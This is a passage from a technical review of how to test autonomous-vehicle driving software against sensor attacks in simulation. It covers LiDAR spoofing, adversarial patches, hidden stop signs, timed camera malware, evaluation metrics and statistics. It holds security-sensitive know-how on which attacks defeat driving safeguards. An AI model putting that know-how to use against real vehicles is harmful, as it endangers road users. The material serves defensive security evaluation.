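A nearby car can provide a view of the road that the attacker hasn't altered. In *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), cars exchange point clouds to check the obstacles each one detects. The method assumes that a spoofer can target only one LiDAR at a time.

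For each obstacle, the software marks the ground under it and the ground hidden behind it as occupied. If any part of the obstacle lies where the other car detects open road, the software classifies the obstacle as false. It runs a similar check on scattered points that belong to no recognised object, because they may be hiding something. The car then avoids only the ground that both cars mark as occupied.

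The researchers tested this in CARLA with two cars 20 metres apart:

- They placed a false cylinder with a radius of one metre eight metres ahead of one car. The other car saw nothing there, so the software rejected the cylinder.
- They hid a pedestrian 12 metres ahead behind a cloud of random points. The software recognised the attack and still marked the pedestrian's position as unsafe.
- They repeated this with a smaller cloud, which the pedestrian blocked from the other car's view. The software again kept the position marked as unsafe.

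In a separate run, a car steered around an unsafe area the software had identified. These are individual demonstrations, and the researchers give no rates of false alarms or missed attacks. They also describe a check for objects shaped to evade LiDAR detectors, but they didn't simulate any such objects.

The defence depends on the other car sending genuine scans. If that car sent a false scan of an empty road, the area that both cars mark as occupied would no longer include a real obstacle. A false obstacle in the other car's blind spot would also pass as real, because the software treats hidden ground as occupied. The method allows for sensor noise and gaps between points, but a larger error in the cars' relative positions could make a real obstacle look false. The method also helps only when another car with a LiDAR is nearby and sharing its data.

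### What tracking and prediction add

A tracker rejects a false obstacle that appears too briefly or jumps too far between scans. How long the obstacle must last depends on the confirmation rule. Shimizu and colleagues, for example, tested a rule that requires nine detections in twelve periods. Once the tracker confirms the obstacle, it can prolong the error by keeping the obstacle through scans in which the attack fails.

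Attackers can also make the tracker lose a real object without hiding it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues demonstrated this with a nuScenes recording and AB3DMOT, a 3D object tracker. They changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker started a new track for the supposed motorcycle and discarded the car's track and its history. The new track was too short for the prediction program, so the car's predicted path disappeared. This takes less control than removing the car from every frame, but the researchers edited the labels directly rather than through a physical attack.

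Prediction can turn a small position error into a large one. If a false car seems to move sideways at two metres per second, the software will predict that in two seconds it will be four metres to the side, in the next lane. In another test by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, an error of less than a metre in the self-driving car's estimate of its own position led the software to predict that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car.

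Complete driving systems contain simple rules that limit errors from false readings. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, Apollo smooths an object's path before predicting its movement and may make no prediction for an object that moves too slowly. If the object is close and the road has no clear lane markings, Apollo uses the neural predictor that earlier researchers attacked. Otherwise, it bases its prediction mainly on lane information. A tester who connects a detector, a tracker and a predictor without such rules may find attacks that would fail against Apollo.

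Sustained errors are also harder to produce than single ones, because an attack that works in most frames can still fail if it has to work in all of them. The survey reviews one attack on prediction in which sustaining the error for six frames was much harder than causing it in one.

### Why the traffic situation matters

The planner can ignore a false obstacle outside the car's path, but a false obstacle in the lane usually forces a stop or a detour. A very cautious planner can amplify the error by stopping even for objects beside the road. Errors that affect planning indirectly, such as detecting an object late or wrongly perceiving that another car is changing lanes, cause a crash only in particular situations.

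Testers can study this stage by editing the information that reaches the planner. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) built a tool for this in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*. They used the driving simulator OpenDS with control software in MATLAB. The tested car had to cross a one-way street where five other cars had the right of way. Its control software looked for a gap in the traffic and adjusted the car's speed to reach the junction at the right moment.

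The researchers completed 8,695 baseline runs, which already included ordinary sensor errors, and 9,661 runs with the tool switched on. The odds in the table are runs with a collision divided by runs without one.

| Injected error | What reached the control software | Odds of a collision compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | one car was missing | 5.20 times |
| Blind region | all cars in part of the view were missing | 4.92 times |
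| Angular drift | all positions were rotated | 2.52 times |
| Phantom | a car that didn't exist | 2.23 times |
| Delay | positions from a moment earlier | 1.81 times |
| Distance error | all cars seemed nearer or farther away | 1.46 times, possibly by chance |

Baseline collisions happened in slightly more than 1 percent of runs. Fivefold odds therefore correspond to a collision in about 6 percent.

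The details of the error mattered as much as its type. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect, while one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Rotating all positions 25 degrees right raised the odds to 7.23 times the baseline, but rotating them left made no clear difference. When the missing or phantom car was third in the line of traffic, the odds fell to about a quarter of the baseline. These patterns probably come from the layout of this junction, and a different layout could reverse them.

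The study also reports that the closest distance between the cars fell from 8.62 metres to 7.02 on average. The injected errors can't account for all of this drop. In the runs designed for permanent errors, each run had a 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 percent chance of receiving an error, so on average only 18 percent of them should have contained one. The average distance across all these runs still fell by 1.73 metres. If the runs without errors matched the baseline, the distance in the affected runs would have had to fall by about 9.5 metres on average, which is more than the baseline distance.

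Something else must therefore have differed between the two groups. The collision results are more believable because the odds of a collision rose with the probability of an error. They showed no clear increase at 1 and 5 percent but reached 8.53 times the baseline at 50 percent. The unexplained difference could have affected these results too.

With direct injection, the tester doesn't need to simulate light, sensors or neural networks, and can apply the same error to different modular systems. The method can also represent a failure whose cause is still unknown. But like any edit to the object list, it gives no evidence that an attacker could produce the error, and it bypasses the checks that might have removed the error earlier.

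Nascimento and colleagues say that their approach also suits learning-based driving software. That is true for networks that receive a list of objects, but not for purely end-to-end ones.

### Patches that stop the car but cannot steer it

The last stage, control, may smooth out a brake command that lasts only a frame or two, but it can't detect that a longer one is due to a false obstacle. For steering, however, the software can compare the neural network's output with the planned route. Wong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University showed in November 2025 how much this comparison matters.

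The attacks targeted TCP, NEAT and Rails, three camera-based agents from the CARLA Leaderboard. The tests took place on a straight road and at a right turn in Town 2, an urban map in CARLA. When not attacked, all three agents drove through both places without an infraction.

To design a patch, the researchers first drove each agent through the location several times and recorded its camera images. They inserted a patch into these images at the correct size and angle, then adjusted its pixels until the network's output came closer to their goal. For an agent that outputs waypoints, the stopping patch minimised the sum of their squared distances from the car, because waypoints that bunch up at the car tell it to stay where it is. For an agent that outputs commands directly, the steering patch minimised

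a × (speed − target speed)² + b × (steering − target steering)²

where a and b set the importance of each goal. Agents with waypoints had an equivalent formula. Further terms kept the patch printable and its pattern smooth.

The stopping patches halted all three agents on the straight road, so none completed the route. The researchers also tested TCP with a patch of random noise and one designed without corrections for colour and lighting, and the car drove past both. Each result was the same in three trials. But the researchers had switched off CARLA's lighting effects on the surface of the patch, so the test doesn't show whether a printed patch would work in sunlight or shade.

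The steering patches were meant to push the car into the opposite lane on the straight road and make it miss the right turn. They changed the direction the TCP and NEAT networks predicted, but both cars stayed in their lanes. When the predicted path points too far from the next GPS target, these agents ignore the prediction and steer towards the target. The GPS rule compares directions and not speeds, which probably explains why it didn't prevent the stops.

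Wong and colleagues then switched off these rules to see what was protecting each car. TCP now followed the patch and left its lane. NEAT still made the right turn, probably because its PID controller weakened the patch's effect.

They also replaced the network's prediction with a constant left turn. Both cars kept to their lanes with the rules on, even though this error was stronger than any the patch had produced, but left their lanes with the rules off. NEAT's controller could therefore resist the weaker error from the patch but not a large and lasting one.

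The published steering results cover only TCP and NEAT. Rails would have been a useful comparison because its network outputs commands directly and doesn't use GPS targets, so it lacks the check that protected the other two.

The rules also have drawbacks. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPS-based rules caused driving errors without any attack. An agent that falls back on GPS also relies more on a signal that an attacker can falsify, although this study's threat model excluded such attacks.

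Based on the Leaderboard's routes in Town 2, the researchers estimate that the GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30 percent of locations. Elsewhere, an attack could still fail because of the controller, the shape of the road or the patch itself.

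## Measuring whether the car survives

Whether a car survives an attack depends on whether testers count collisions or completed trips. A car that a roadside patch has stopped in its lane may have hit nothing, but it hasn't finished its trip.

### What the usual measures leave out

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Route completion | share of the route that the car covers | anything it hits on the way |
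| Collisions | contact with people, vehicles or objects | near misses and stalled cars |
| Infractions | offences such as running a red light | offences the car had no chance to commit |
| Driving score | route completion reduced by penalties | the kind of failure behind a low score |
| Minimum distance | the closest the car comes to anything | how fast it was approaching |
| Time to collision | time until impact if nobody changes speed or direction | nearby objects that the car isn't approaching |

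These measures also affect one another. A collision often blocks the road or uses up the time limit, so it lowers route completion too, as *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out.

Time to collision captures near misses:

time to collision = gap / closing speed

Suppose the tested car brakes for a false obstacle and slows to 5 metres per second. The car behind is 12 metres away and still travelling at 13 metres per second. The gap shrinks by 8 metres every second, so at these speeds the cars will collide in 1.5 seconds. The tester has to calculate this time from the true positions in the simulator, because the tested car's own data contain the false obstacle.

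The driving score combines several measures into one number. The current formula, from CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, is

driving score = route completion / (1 + sum of penalties)

The penalty is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle and 0.4 for running a red light. A car that hits a pedestrian and drives on to its destination scores 100 / 2 = 50. A car that stops for a false obstacle after 40 percent of the route and never moves again scores at most 40.

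The older formula, which Sahu and colleagues used in their camera tests, multiplies the score by 0.6 for each vehicle hit. Suppose a car hits one vehicle in every tenth of the route. It scores 0.6 if it finishes, but 7.2 if an attack stops it after a fifth of the route, so the attack improves its score twelvefold. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) showed in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* that this formula rewarded competitors for stopping early, and CARLA Leaderboard replaced it in March 2025 for that reason. Under the current formula, the same car scores 12.5 if it finishes and 8.3 if it stops after a fifth of the route.

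A driving agent can also score well while making bad decisions. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) tested agents in CARLA in situations where some passages were blocked and the right choice was to stop. BridgeDrive had the fourth-highest driving score, 71.8, but chose correctly less often than any other agent, with an accuracy of 0.26. TF++ had the lowest driving score, 59.5, but almost twice the accuracy, 0.49. In one of the tests, TF++ stopped at every blocked passage.

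Some benchmarks instead report a success rate, which counts a route only if the car earns the full driving score. A success rate is easier to interpret, but it ignores how serious a failure is, as *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes, so scraping a bollard counts the same as hitting a pedestrian.

### Separate verdicts for safety, function and recovery

A tester can avoid these problems by giving each run three verdicts:

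- **Safety:** the car has no collision, commits no dangerous infraction, and stays within set limits for deceleration and time to collision.
- **Function:** it reaches its destination within an agreed margin of the golden run's time.
- **Recovery:** after the attack ends, it returns to its lane and normal speed within a set time, without help.

| What the car does | Safety | Function | Recovery |
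|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes gently for a false obstacle, drives on when it vanishes and arrives slightly late | pass | pass | pass |
| Stops gently and stays there after the attack ends | pass | fail | fail |
| Runs a red light during the attack, then drives normally and arrives on time | fail | pass | pass |
| Hits another car, which ends the run | fail | fail | no verdict |

The second row assumes that the car stops somewhere harmless. A stationary car in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous, so the scene needs traffic behind the tested car.

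### The Florence study

In *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022) attacked Learning by Cheating, the same camera-based agent that Ramakrishna and colleagues tested with ANTI-CARLA. The agent dates from 2019, so this University of Florence study provides little evidence about current driving software. But its design is simple, and its published counts are detailed enough to check.

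The researchers used two kinds of route, one with a single right turn and one with several turns and crossings. They ran each kind in Town01, where the agent had been trained, and in Town02, which was new to it. A run counted as completed if the car reached its destination within the time it would need at an average of 10 km/h. The run ended at the first collision. The researchers made 30 golden runs in each of these four configurations, then repeated them with four attacks on the camera image:

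- HopSkipJump starts with a heavily altered image and reduces the change for as long as the network's answer stays wrong.
- Spatial Transformation rotates and shifts the image.
- The Basic Iterative Method applies the fast gradient sign method repeatedly in small steps.
- NewtonFool changes pixels to make the network less confident in its original answer.

The attack code ran inside the driving software and altered the image at every step of the simulation.

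| Condition | Completed, out of 120 | Collisions | Timeouts | Red lights ignored, out of lights encountered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden runs | 96 | 19 | 5 | 28 of 417 |
| HopSkipJump | 62 | 56 | 2 | 162 of 339 |
| Spatial Transformation | 97 | 18 | 5 | 26 of 420 |
| Basic Iterative Method | 0 | 120 | 0 | none encountered |
| NewtonFool | 20 | 99 | 1 | 156 of 227 |

The Basic Iterative Method did the most damage but caused no red-light offences, because every car left the road before it reached a traffic light. With HopSkipJump, 62 cars arrived, but the cars ignored 48 percent of the lights, compared with 7 percent in the golden runs. A run could count as completed even if the car ran red lights, so some of those 62 cars would probably fail if safety were judged separately. The study can't show whether a car recovers after an attack, because the attacks never stopped.

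The golden runs, which have no attack, keep the tester from blaming the attack for every failure. With HopSkipJump, 58 runs failed, compared with 24 without an attack, so the attack accounts for a net 34 failures. On the single-turn route in Town01, 27 of 30 cars arrived both with and without the attack.

### How much 30 runs can tell

The completion rate in 30 runs is only an estimate of the true rate, the share that would finish if the tester could repeat the test endlessly. A 95 percent Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. Its limits are

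(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n the number of runs and z = 1.96. The table applies this to the hardest configuration, the route with several turns in Town02.

| Condition | Completed, out of 30 | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Golden runs | 15 | 33 to 67 percent |
| HopSkipJump | 4 | 5 to 30 percent |
| Spatial Transformation | 17 | 39 to 73 percent |
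| Basic Iterative Method | 0 | 0 to 11 percent |
| NewtonFool | 0 | 0 to 11 percent |

HopSkipJump clearly lowered the car's completion rate, but the same method applied to the difference puts the drop anywhere between 13 and 55 percentage points. Even with no completions in 30 runs, the true completion rate could be as high as about 11 percent. The four Basic Iterative Method configurations together had no completions in 120 runs, which lowers that upper limit to 3 percent.

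Piazzesi and colleagues also altered the network's internal values, but ran each setting only five times. In some settings the car arrived in all five runs, but that result is still consistent with a true completion rate as low as 57 percent.

These intervals assume that the runs are independent, and the Florence runs may not have been. The researchers used the same random seed for every run, so vehicles and pedestrians always started in the same places. They also list six kinds of weather, so each may have had only five runs. In the extreme case where weather alone decided the outcome, the 15 completed golden runs would represent three kinds of weather out of six, and the interval would widen to between 19 and 81 percent.

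### An attack that seemed to do nothing

With Spatial Transformation, 97 cars arrived, one more than without an attack. The 95 percent interval for the difference in completion rate runs from 9 percentage points lower under attack to 11 higher. The study therefore rules out a large effect of this attack as the researchers configured it, but not a small one.

The attack probably returned images that were almost or completely unchanged, so the result doesn't show that the agent can cope with rotated and shifted images. The settings allowed rotations of up to 160 degrees and shifts of up to 80 percent of the image. An image altered that much would be nearly upside down or mostly missing, and a car could hardly drive normally with it.

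One possible reason is that the attack searches for a change that makes a network assign an image to the wrong class, while Learning by Cheating predicts waypoints, so the attack may have had no usable sign of success. The other three attacks ran through the same code and did affect the driving, so the altered images were probably reaching the network.

Piazzesi and colleagues don't report how far the images changed. A tester could save the images before and after the attack and measure the difference. If the images changed a lot, the agent resisted the attack, but if they barely changed, the result is inconclusive. A tester could also rotate every image by a fixed angle, starting with a few degrees and increasing it until the car begins to fail.

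### Why identical runs end differently

A test is flaky if it passes in one run and fails in another with nothing changed. CARLA's developers promise identical repeats under strict settings, but researchers have found considerable variation in practice. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) reports that when scenes with cars and pedestrians were repeated, positions differed from their average by up to 59 centimetres. One likely cause is that a game engine runs many calculations in parallel, and their order can change from run to run.

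The deviation stayed within one centimetre only when the computer was at no more than 75 percent load and the run ended at the first collision. The second condition is awkward for security tests because testers can't see whether the car recovers from a collision if the run ends there.

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how often this changes the verdict. They ran each test ten times, with 1,000 tests for each of two driving systems in CARLA and 100 for Transfuser. The table shows the percentage of tests that passed in some runs and failed in others.

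| Driving system | Keeping its lane | Distance from vehicles | Distance from static objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's Traffic Manager | 6.0 | 6.6 | 16.3 | 4.0 |
| Pylot, a modular system | 1.2 | 6.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Transfuser, an end-to-end system | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A zero doesn't mean that the car drove well, since a car that fails every time is also consistent. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found physically impossible events in only one. In the others, the car's behavior varied between runs in ways that could reveal real defects, so a tester should examine a run that differs from the rest before discarding it.

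Rerunning tests and keeping the worst result also finds more failures. With Pylot, the number of tests that failed on distance from other vehicles rose from 19 to 66. A tester who compares the worst of ten attacked runs with a single golden run will therefore exaggerate the attack's effect. The attacked and golden conditions need the same number of runs and the same rule for combining the results.

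In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each and found varying results in 40 of them. In one scenario, the car met another at a four-way junction. It sometimes passed safely, sometimes crashed, sometimes got stuck facing the other car, and sometimes got stuck and then crashed while trying to get through. If an attack had been active in only one of these runs and the car had crashed, a tester could easily have blamed the attack.

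Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin report in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* that the share of flaky scenarios rose to 96 of 220, or 43.6 percent, with a newer version of CARLA and a newer agent. But they count a scenario as flaky if the number of infractions changes between runs, so a scenario with one collision in some runs and two in others counts even though the car fails every time. The figure therefore can't be compared directly with those of Amini and colleagues.

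Osikowicz and colleagues also report that the similarity between two runs drops below 10 percent after 12 simulated seconds. The runs differ less than this suggests, because the figure is the product of the similarities of all the observations and commands up to that point. There are 480 of these in 12 seconds, so even an average similarity of 99.5 percent gives a result below 10 percent.

Variation also depends on the driving software. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a rule-based driver produced exactly the same speeds in three runs of a hard-braking scenario, while the speeds of a driver trained by trial and error varied by 3 metres per second on average. A tester who switches driving software should therefore measure the variation again. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest running at least 30 scenarios ten times each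 before the main experiment, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per run.

### Comparing runs in pairs

With paired seeds, the tester runs each seed once without the attack and once with it. Both runs start with the same traffic, so a difficult scene makes both harder. Using many seeds also avoids the main weakness of the Florence runs, which repeated the same starting positions.

Pairing the runs shows how many outcomes changed under attack and in which direction, which can't be worked out from the totals alone. Suppose the results for HopSkipJump in the hardest configuration, 15 completions without the attack and 4 with it, came from 30 pairs. If the four cars that finished under attack had also finished without it, 11 pairs changed, all for the worse. McNemar's exact test, which uses only the pairs with different outcomes, gives p = 0.001. If the four had failed without the attack,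 15 pairs changed for the worse and four for the better, and p rises to 0.02.

Pairing would also help with Spatial Transformation. With totals of 96 and 97, the attack may have changed nothing, or it may have made some cars fail and let about as many others finish. To tell these cases apart, the tester needs a second golden run for every seed. If as many outcomes change between two golden runs as between a golden run and an attacked one, simulator variation is enough to explain the changes.

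Using the same seed doesn't guarantee the same traffic. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA doesn't record how many vehicles and pedestrians it actually placed in the scene, so the tester's script should count them in both runs and save their starting positions. Once the attack changes how the car drives, the surrounding traffic will behave differently too. This difference is part of the attack's effect, so the tester shouldn't correct for it.

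Several collisions in one run shouldn't count as separate evidence, because the first may cause the others. *MOVER* (2026) similarly warns against treating collisions from the same scene as independent. Comparing several attacks also raises the chance of finding a difference by luck. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) therefore combines paired tests with the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons.

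These changes would not make the Florence study much larger than its original 600 runs, 120 of which were golden. With 30 different seeds in each configuration, the same 600 runs would provide 120 pairs for each attack, and a second set of golden runs would add 120 runs. The software is also easier to set up now. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues list the Florence study among those that would have been quicker with PCLA and could have covered several driving agents.

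## What a scripted, perfect attack gets wrong in both directions

With enough paired runs, a tester can show that an attack makes a simulated car crash more often. The runs don't show how often a real attacker could carry out that attack, because the script carries it out every time. The probability of a crash under attack has two parts:

P(crash) = P(error) × P(crash | error) + P(no error) × P(crash | no error)

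"Error" means the sensor error the attacker intended, such as a false car that stays in the LiDAR data for a second. The vertical bar means "given". The second product covers attempts that fail to produce that error, since the car may still crash because of a weaker error or an unrelated mistake.

Perfect manipulation sets P(error) to 1, so the test measures only P(crash | error). Piazzesi and colleagues, for example, altered every image in the Florence study, so their collision rates apply to an attacker who never misses a frame.

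Suppose a car crashes in 80 percent of such runs and never crashes without the error. If a roadside attacker produces the error in 90 percent of attempts, the probability of a crash is 72 percent. If the attacker manages it in 3 percent, the probability is 2.4 percent. The simulation gives 80 percent in both cases.

A low probability of a crash per car can still be a serious danger, because many cars may pass an attack left at the roadside. If 100 cars pass and each has an independent 2.4 percent chance of crashing, the chance of at least one crash is 91 percent. But cars of the same model probably respond alike, so the attack may endanger most of them or almost none.

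### Five false scans in a row

P(error) also depends on how long the error has to last. Suppose a tracker accepts a false car only after detecting it in five consecutive scans. If the attack succeeds independently in each scan with probability p, it succeeds in all of a given five scans with probability p⁵. An attacker who keeps trying has more chances, since any five consecutive scans will do, and a sensor running at ten scans per second completes 20 scans in two seconds.

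| Success per scan | A given five scans all succeed | Five in a row occur within 20 scans |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 59 percent | 99 percent |
| 70 percent | 17 percent | 73 percent |
| 50 percent | 3 percent | 25 percent |

In their graphs of how errors spread, Zhang, Luo and colleagues treat 90 percent success per frame as the minimum for a reliable attack. Even at that rate, an attacker with time for only five scans fails about four times in ten.

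Real successes and failures are rarely independent. An attacker whose aim is good in one scan will probably still be on target a tenth of a second later. Suppose the success rate is still 50 percent on average, but each scan has a 90 percent chance of repeating the previous result. The chance that five consecutive scans all succeed is then 33 percent, compared with 3 percent if the scans were independent. The chance of getting five successes in a row at some point within 20 scans rises from 25 percent to 73 percent.

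Correlation between scans can also hurt the attacker. If successes and failures strictly alternate, the tracker never accepts the false car. If the attack either works for the whole drive or not at all, a 90 percent success rate gives a 90 percent chance of five successes in a row within 20 scans, compared with 99 percent if scans are independent. A realistic script therefore needs the recorded sequence of successes and failures, not just the average success rate.

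Ordinary detection errors also come in streaks. In *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020) recorded ten minutes of simulated driving and counted how many frames in a row the camera detector in Baidu's Apollo missed an object. They report that a streak of 48 missed frames was within the 99th percentile for vehicles, so at least one streak in a hundred lasted that long. If misses were independent, streaks that long would be this common only if the detector missed a vehicle in about 91 percent of frames. Many of these misses were probably badly placed boxes, since they counted a vehicle as missed if the reported box overlapped too little with the true one.

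### Why hidden stop signs did not stay hidden

To hide an object, an attacker has to keep the tracker from starting to track it, or make the tracker drop it. Apollo's tracker drops an object after the detector misses it in six frames in a row. This helps explain why none of the altered stop signs in the 2023 study by Wang and colleagues made the simulated car run the sign. One pattern hid the sign from the detector YOLO v3 in only 12.7 percent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, just before a car at 30 miles per hour had to brake. If the misses were independent, the chance of six in a row would be about one in 240,000.

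The researchers then redesigned the patterns to reflect how a car approaches a sign. At constant speed, the car records far more images in which the sign is small, and images recorded after the last chance to brake don't matter. Earlier attackers had assumed that every sign size in the image was equally common. The new pattern for YOLO v3 hid the sign in 94 percent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, which raises the chance of six misses in a row to 69 percent.

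| Detector | Frames in which the sign was hidden, before and after redesign | Speed | Runs in which the car ran the sign, before and after redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71.2 and 87.8 percent | 25 mph | 0 and 100 percent |
| YOLO v3 | 53.3 and 70.4 percent | 25 mph | 0 and 40 percent |
| YOLO v3 | the same | 30 mph | 0 and 100 percent |
| YOLO v5 | 41.0 and 62.3 percent | 25 mph | 0 and 10 percent |
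| YOLO v5 | the same | 30 mph | 0 and 80 percent |
| YOLO v5 | the same | 35 mph | 0 and 100 percent |

The share of frames in which the stop sign was hidden rose by only about 20 percentage points, but the violation rate rose by an average of 72 points. One pattern hid the sign from YOLO v5 in 62.3 percent of frames and made the car run it in every test at 35 miles per hour. Another hid the sign from YOLO v2 in 71.2 percent of frames but never made the car run it at 25 miles per hour. The share of hidden frames, averaged over all distances, is therefore a poor predictor of whether the car will stop, and a tester who relies on it could overestimate or underestimate the danger.

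The finding that the original patterns caused no violations depended on hard braking. When Wang and colleagues limited braking to 3.4 m/s² instead of 6, an original pattern made the car run the stop sign at 35 miles per hour in 20 percent of runs with Apollo's tracking rule and 50 percent with Autoware's. The pattern hid the sign almost completely beyond 30 metres, and at that speed the car needs 36 metres to stop under the lower braking limit, compared with 20 under the higher one.

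It also applied only to stop signs. An earlier T-shirt pattern designed to hide pedestrians from detectors led to collisions in about 47 percent of simulated runs, and the redesigned version led to collisions in 82 percent.

The study also reports inconsistent results for the runs without an attack. Its first results table lists no violations in these runs at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour. But the later comparison omits three of the nine combinations of detector and speed, and the researchers say they included only combinations in which the car never ran the sign without an attack.

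*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the main finding as a reason to run closed-loop tests on real hardware. The T-shirt experiment by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues shows a similar gap. Their hidden pattern made the detector they had designed it on report a stop sign in 32.57 percent of cases, compared with 0.66 percent for the plain flower, but it had no clear advantage over the flower in the driving test. When they enlarged the pedestrian until the picture was as big as a real stop sign, the attack worked with one pedestrian, which it never did at normal size. A tester who used only the enlarged figure would have reported a successful attack that nobody could carry out.

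There is a similar gap in effect between editing pixels and placing a pattern in the scene. In *Off the Rails* (2026), digital attacks badly degraded a planner called GTRS-Dense, but a patch meant to imitate a physical attack lowered its score by at most 3.3 percent. The researchers attribute the small drop to the difficulty of designing one patch for many scenes and warn against treating it as evidence of general resistance.

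### Tests on commercial cars

The stop-sign simulations used driving software assembled for research. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested hiding attacks on commercial cars. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands in the United States, and drove them past printed signs on the roof of a car park. One model recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs and one recognised both, which made five pairings of car and sign.

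The researchers reproduced three published attacks and designed each on two publicly available detectors, without access to the cars' software. They tested each of the resulting 30 combinations three times. The attack never worked in 28 of them and worked all three times in the other two. In both, the attack hid a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers against detectors not used to design the attacks.

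The two percentages measure different things. Earlier researchers mostly counted the frames in which a detector missed the sign, while this study counted the drives in which the car failed to display it in time. The chance of success against a particular car can also be much higher than 6.67 percent. Two of the six stop-sign patterns always worked on one model, and an attacker who could test patterns on that model beforehand would choose one of those. Each combination of pattern and model that failed was tried only three times, which is too few to rule out a fairly high success rate.

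Most of the cars had a feature that makes hiding harder. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still remembered the sign. If a car has m separate chances to register a sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability x, then

P(a real sign stays hidden) = xᵐ

P(a fake sign appears) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

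If an attack has five chances and a 50 percent success rate at each, it will hide a real sign all five times in only 3 percent of cases, but make a fake sign appear at least once in 97 percent. Scored frame by frame, both attacks would have a 50 percent success rate.

Wang and colleagues extended these formulas to success rates that vary with distance and applied them to measurements of printed signs. For three hiding attacks designed with full knowledge of the detector, the average success rate fell from 56.8 to 6.6 percent, from 87.1 to 45.1 percent, and from 47.5 to 5.2 percent.

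The new figures depend heavily on how quickly a car can memorise a sign, and the experiments show only that one second is enough. Suppose a car approaches from 30 metres at 30 miles per hour, and the attack has a 90 percent probability of succeeding each time the car could memorise the sign. If memorising takes one second, the formula puts the probability of hiding the sign at 79 percent. If it takes a twentieth of a second, the probability is below 1 percent. The researchers averaged over this range. They also treated each attempt as independent, although images taken a twentieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so the formula probably underestimates how often the attack would hide the sign.

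Memory can't be the only reason the attacks failed, because the one car without it resisted all six stop-sign patterns, and the one car the attackers fooled had memory. The low speed probably contributed too. The cars drove at 5 miles per hour for safety, which gave them six times as long to recognise each sign as they would have had at 30.

The same memory helps an attacker make the car detect a sign that isn't there. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested pictures that look like logos or graffiti to people but like traffic signs to a detector. Two commercial systems recognised the false sign in 97 percent of tests, but these tests did not measure braking. In separate simulations that did, the pictures always caused an unnecessary emergency stop, while earlier attacks of this kind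 never did.

The evidence from commercial cars doesn't show that they are generally safe from these attacks. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported an attack that consistently deceived one commercial system under real driving conditions. The later tests suggest that results from one model are weak evidence about another.

### Safeguards that the test leaves out

A test also overstates the danger if it omits safeguards that would have prevented the crash, such as the GPS rules that overrode the steering patches of Wong and colleagues or, in a car with driver assistance, the driver.

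*Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022) describes attacks that caused a hazard in almost every simulated run when nobody intervened. A simulated driver with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds prevented 83.3 percent of the hazards from false acceleration and 58.8 percent of those from false braking. The driver prevented none of the hazards from false steering, because they developed in less than 1.63 seconds. Leaving out the driver therefore greatly exaggerates the danger of false acceleration but hardly changes that of false steering.

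The results also depend on the driver's assumed reaction time. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), drivers who reacted within one second prevented 77.5 percent of accidents from one type of steering error, while drivers who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40 percent. Automatic safeguards and the driver together prevented at most 53.33 percent of the accidents caused by attacks on lane keeping. These results don't apply to a driverless taxi, which should be tested without a driver.

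### Attacks that wait for the right moment

Most of the errors so far make attacks look too dangerous. A fixed script can also make them look too harmless, because it starts at a set time whether or not the car is vulnerable. A false obstacle does little while the car waits at a red light but may cause a crash when another car is following closely at speed.

RoboTack, an attack program Jha and colleagues built in 2020, provides early evidence of how much timing matters. It represents malware that alters camera images inside the car, so that the driving software stops detecting another road user or misjudges where they are heading. The researchers tested it in the LGSVL simulator on Apollo, which also used a LiDAR. One version predicted when an attack would be most dangerous, while the other attacked at a random time for a random period.

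| Situation | Collisions with random timing | Collisions with chosen timing |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead seems to vanish | 4.4 percent | 31.7 percent |
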